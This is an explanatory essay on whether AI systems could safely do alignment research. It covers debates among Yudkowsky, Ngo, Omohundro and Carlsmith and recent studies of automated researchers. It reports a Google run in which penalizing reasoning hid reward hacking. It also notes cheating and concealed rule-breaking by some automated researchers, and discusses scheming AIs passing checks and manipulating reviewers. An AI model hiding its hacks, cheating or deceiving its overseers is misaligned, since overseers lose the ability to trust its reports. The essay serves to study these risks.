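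People sometimes describe how hard alignment is by comparing it with other problems. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, drew up a scale that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo program and the mathematical problem P versus NP, to impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a long survey of progress in the field, compares the task with building the steam engine, which sounds encouraging because people did build it.

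*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from January 2026, argues that a problem of that difficulty could still kill everyone. In its hypothetical, someone has to build a steam-powered vehicle in 1765 with only steam pumps to learn from, and a bad mistake means death. According to the essay, the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built such a vehicle a few years later without brakes and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Pumps don't need brakes, so experience with pumps wouldn't have taught anyone to include them.

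The essay is right that the comparison leaves out retries. Inventors had decades to build steam engines, watch them break and try again. A problem that takes decades of failures to solve can be modest by engineering standards and still be too hard for anyone who has to succeed the first time. People might still succeed at alignment, because they can run far more tests on AI than Cugnot could on pumps, and some are already working on safeguards.

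### An accidental penalty at Google

Google recently reported a case where a method seemed to work while the problem got worse. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without properly doing the task. A coding model might tamper with a test so that its faulty program passes. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

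*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses Google's safety work on the model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

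The problem had grown by about a quarter, but anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Yudkowsky described this danger in 2022, writing that developers who train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly get better thoughts and partly get bad ones that are harder to detect.

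The model need not have been plotting to deceive anyone, since it could avoid the penalty just by leaving suspicious words out of its reasoning. Google also found the fault in a small run, without serious consequences, and learned from it. It doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and it gave this result as an example of why. This is the kind of safe learning that Christiano expects. But Google could discover the mistake because it could also examine the solutions themselves. With a system whose solutions nobody could judge, the falling count of suspicious words might have been the only evidence available.

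## Could AI systems write the book?

If a century of research would produce the Textbook, perhaps AI systems could do that research in a few years. Ngo suggested something like this about twenty minutes before Yudkowsky brought up the Textbook. Ngo was fairly hopeful, partly because he thought AIs would eventually do most of the work. To stop anyone from building a lethal AI, he proposed a pivotal act in which an AI would "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can."

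Yudkowsky replied that this would take extreme levels of alignment in extremely dangerous territory, and that anyone who could manage it should perform some easier pivotal act first. He would rather have an AI design microscopic machines, which he also considers lethally dangerous, because that wouldn't require the AI to write AI code or model human psychology in tremendous detail. He guessed that the first usable alignment solution would be 98% keeping the AI away from dangerous topics it didn't need and 2% letting it think about one dangerous topic without killing anybody. An AI that researches alignment can hardly avoid those topics, because they are what it studies.

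Ngo answered that he expected AIs to be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower work such as alignment research, before they were strongly superhuman at seeking power. He argued that evolution selected humans for seeking power and hardly at all for doing science, whereas developers can train an AI on science directly. Yudkowsky agreed "in a certain broad sense" that an AI as good as Einstein at science would be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. But he thought Ngo would overestimate the gap until Ngo knew what the two abilities had in common. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars, because nobody can train a system to be very good at the first without bringing it close to being good at the second.

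### Checking the author's work

Even if the AI can do the research, people still have to decide whether to believe the results. For a mathematical proof this is easy. The AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a short program confirms that each line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines. If the program works, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. In Yudkowsky's September 2021 chat, Omohundro gave the example of Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. Its checker is about 500 lines long and quickly verifies all 38,000 theorems.

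No program exists that can check whether a chapter on how to align a superintelligence is correct. Readers can look for gaps in the argument and run whatever experiments are safe. But the chapter's most important claim is about a system they can't safely test, so they have to judge that claim by the argument for it. An AI that is cleverer than its readers and wants to mislead them will write an argument they find convincing.

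A guest in the chat was more hopeful, arguing that people could check explanations and proofs they could never have produced. Yudkowsky answered that an untrustworthy superintelligence could argue people into false beliefs, or manipulate them in ways he wouldn't understand even after someone told him what had happened. He said readers would therefore need some reason to think the AI was aligned before they dared to look at its arguments, and asked the guest, "How did you get that prior belief?"

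The guest said the plan didn't start with a superintelligence. People would do the work "the hard way", as if they had no AI, and use AI to speed up only the parts they knew how to check. They could then use the faster process to check harder parts. Yudkowsky replied that somebody using stolen code would take the easy way and end the world while this plan still needed fifty years of research. He also expected errors to creep in whenever developers trained a fast AI to imitate a slow, careful process. His first reply was that checking fails against a superintelligence, but this one is mostly about time. If the guest's method worked and people had fifty years, they might be able to produce the book.

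Omohundro wanted to avoid the judgment by requiring a formal proof of safety before any AI runs. To keep a robot butler on the premises, for example, engineers would describe the robot, its program and the boundaries of the property in a formal language, and prove that the robot stays inside. Yudkowsky asked what theorem people would prove about a whole mind. They can prove limits on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but those errors aren't what would make an AI deadly. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the theorem means "this AI won't harm us" and whether the assumptions describe the real world.

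In a 2023 follow-up interview, Ryan Sean Adams, a host of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, asked Yudkowsky whether an almost superintelligent AI could just tell people how to fix alignment. According to the *Transcript*, Yudkowsky replied that this "reduces the problem of solving alignment to the problem of solving alignment." He said a superintelligence could tell people if it wanted to, but whoever had made it want to would already have solved the problem.

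He allowed one exception, which was that the AI would give a correct answer if a powerful being from a distant supercluster of galaxies rewarded it for one. This suggests that an AI with bad motives could still write a good book if only correct chapters earned a reward. But whoever gives the reward has to recognize which chapters are correct. Yudkowsky said listeners already found it hard to tell whether he was being truthful about alignment, whereas a claim about the tensile strength of sapphire is easier to check.

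### Theorem proving as a test case

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that a shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, but denied that this had much to do with solving alignment. By late 2026 AI systems had produced machine-checkable proofs of major open results. One of these results was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, as Scott Aaronson reported that November in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

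Ngo had expected that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the outside world. Results like this one support the part about ability, but they don't show what goals, if any, the systems had.

Yudkowsky had allowed for such proofs, so they aren't evidence against his view. They also don't confirm that a shallow system is enough, because people can check a proof without learning how deeply its author understands mathematics.

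Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much alignment research resembles mathematics, and no theorem can settle that. In the same conversation, they identified several ways in which science is harder than mathematics to delegate to AI. People have to judge the results. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which means planning actions based on their expected consequences. An AI that only has to output a machine-checkable proof of a given theorem needs none of this.

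### A more modest author

Yudkowsky's objections are strongest when the book's author is a superintelligence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a less ambitious goal, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify. He also thinks that any AI able to seize control could do research at this level, so somebody would probably have a suitable AI for at least some time before the danger arrived. This is close to Ngo's order of events, though nobody knows how long that period would last.

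Carlsmith explains the checking problem with a textbook on string theory. A physicist can read it and check its claims. Someone who can't follow the mathematics can still consider how it was produced, including the professors' reputations and the peer review. People can similarly evaluate an AI author by studying how it behaves on tasks they can check and by looking inside the network for signs of deception. This could answer Yudkowsky's question about where the prior belief comes from. That answer fails if the AI is scheming, meaning secretly working toward power, because it could then behave well on exactly those tasks.

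How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experiments on AI systems, which he thinks people can evaluate about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He worries more about conceptual work, such as deciding what could go wrong with a system nobody has built, where people can do little except think and argue. People have a poor record at this, and Carlsmith quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that they have argued for ten years about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Christiano, although both are honest and neither is an alien. AI authors would be alien and might be lying, so their arguments would be harder to judge. Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, where he says people can see and verify the results.

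Carlsmith proposes automating the experiments first and using them to find better ways to check the conceptual work. For instance, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reach those results with the AI's help. If a method works in tests like this, where the answer is known to somebody, developers have some reason to trust it on questions nobody has answered.

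A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that AI capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue, and they can recover from failures. Progress in alignment depends on human judgment, which may be faulty, and some failures are permanent. If the reader is right, AI will speed up capabilities research, which creates the danger, more than it speeds up alignment research.

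*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* opposes using AI to solve alignment at all. It argues that this means attacking a problem of unknown difficulty with untried methods when failure would kill everyone, and that the more work people hand over to AI, the harder it is to tell whether the plan is working. A commenter agreed that the risk was unacceptably high, but replied that this doesn't make failure more likely than not. The commenter seems right, and the objection would apply to almost any plan for building a superintelligence. It is a better argument for not building one soon than for keeping AI out of the research.

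### What automated researchers have done

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from April 2026, reports measured results from a test in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. This setup stands in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's best possible performance that training recovers. If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80 with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 70 has recovered half the gap.

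Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of nine copies of Claude then recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the AIs' method, which worked very well in the experiment, produced no gains in production. Yudkowsky fears this kind of failure with a superintelligence, though here the only consequence for Anthropic was a disappointing result.

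Methods carried over better in a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each AI proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the AIs had never seen, and still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

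Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AIs took about six hours on average to do so. The AIs cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gave the AIs an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AIs' figure was the best of around 150 attempts. Still, AIs that started from a human idea did no better than AIs that chose their own direction.

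That last result seems to conflict with *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), but the two papers studied different tasks. In the August study, people had already chosen the faults and the tests that measured them. *Aligning Autoresearch*, published in October, examined how AI agents create new tests, and found that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. The two papers suggest that AIs are good at improving a score but still need help deciding what to score, which is what much of the Textbook would have to be about.

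Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 AI research runs. Some AIs resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. This rate is low, but it counts only cheating that the monitoring detected.

### Honest mistakes

An AI author could also get the book wrong without meaning to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AIs with no hidden aims could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment that a new system is safe. Developers train AIs to produce research that people approve of. Where people can't tell good work from bad, this training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining errors may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py"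 and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Combining many results is another source of error. For illustration, suppose ten papers each test whether a new AI is scheming, and each test has a 30% chance of missing a schemer. If the tests are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how AIs work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that defeats every test, the probability that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Every paper could report its own uncertainty correctly, and someone who combined the results as if they were independent would still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these hidden connections than human research, because copies of one model share the same training. In the August study, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed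 the code that other copies had written.

Other sciences correct shared mistakes through further testing. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has no safe equivalent, because people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after releasing a misaligned AI. AI systems that do research can get through a century's worth of thinking and safe experiments quickly. But Yudkowsky's imagined century also includes unlimited retries after a system kills everyone, which faster research can't provide.

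Carlsmith replies that people often correctly predict things they have never tested. Before handing his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. But he knows Bob and has met many other people, while nobody has any experience with superintelligences.
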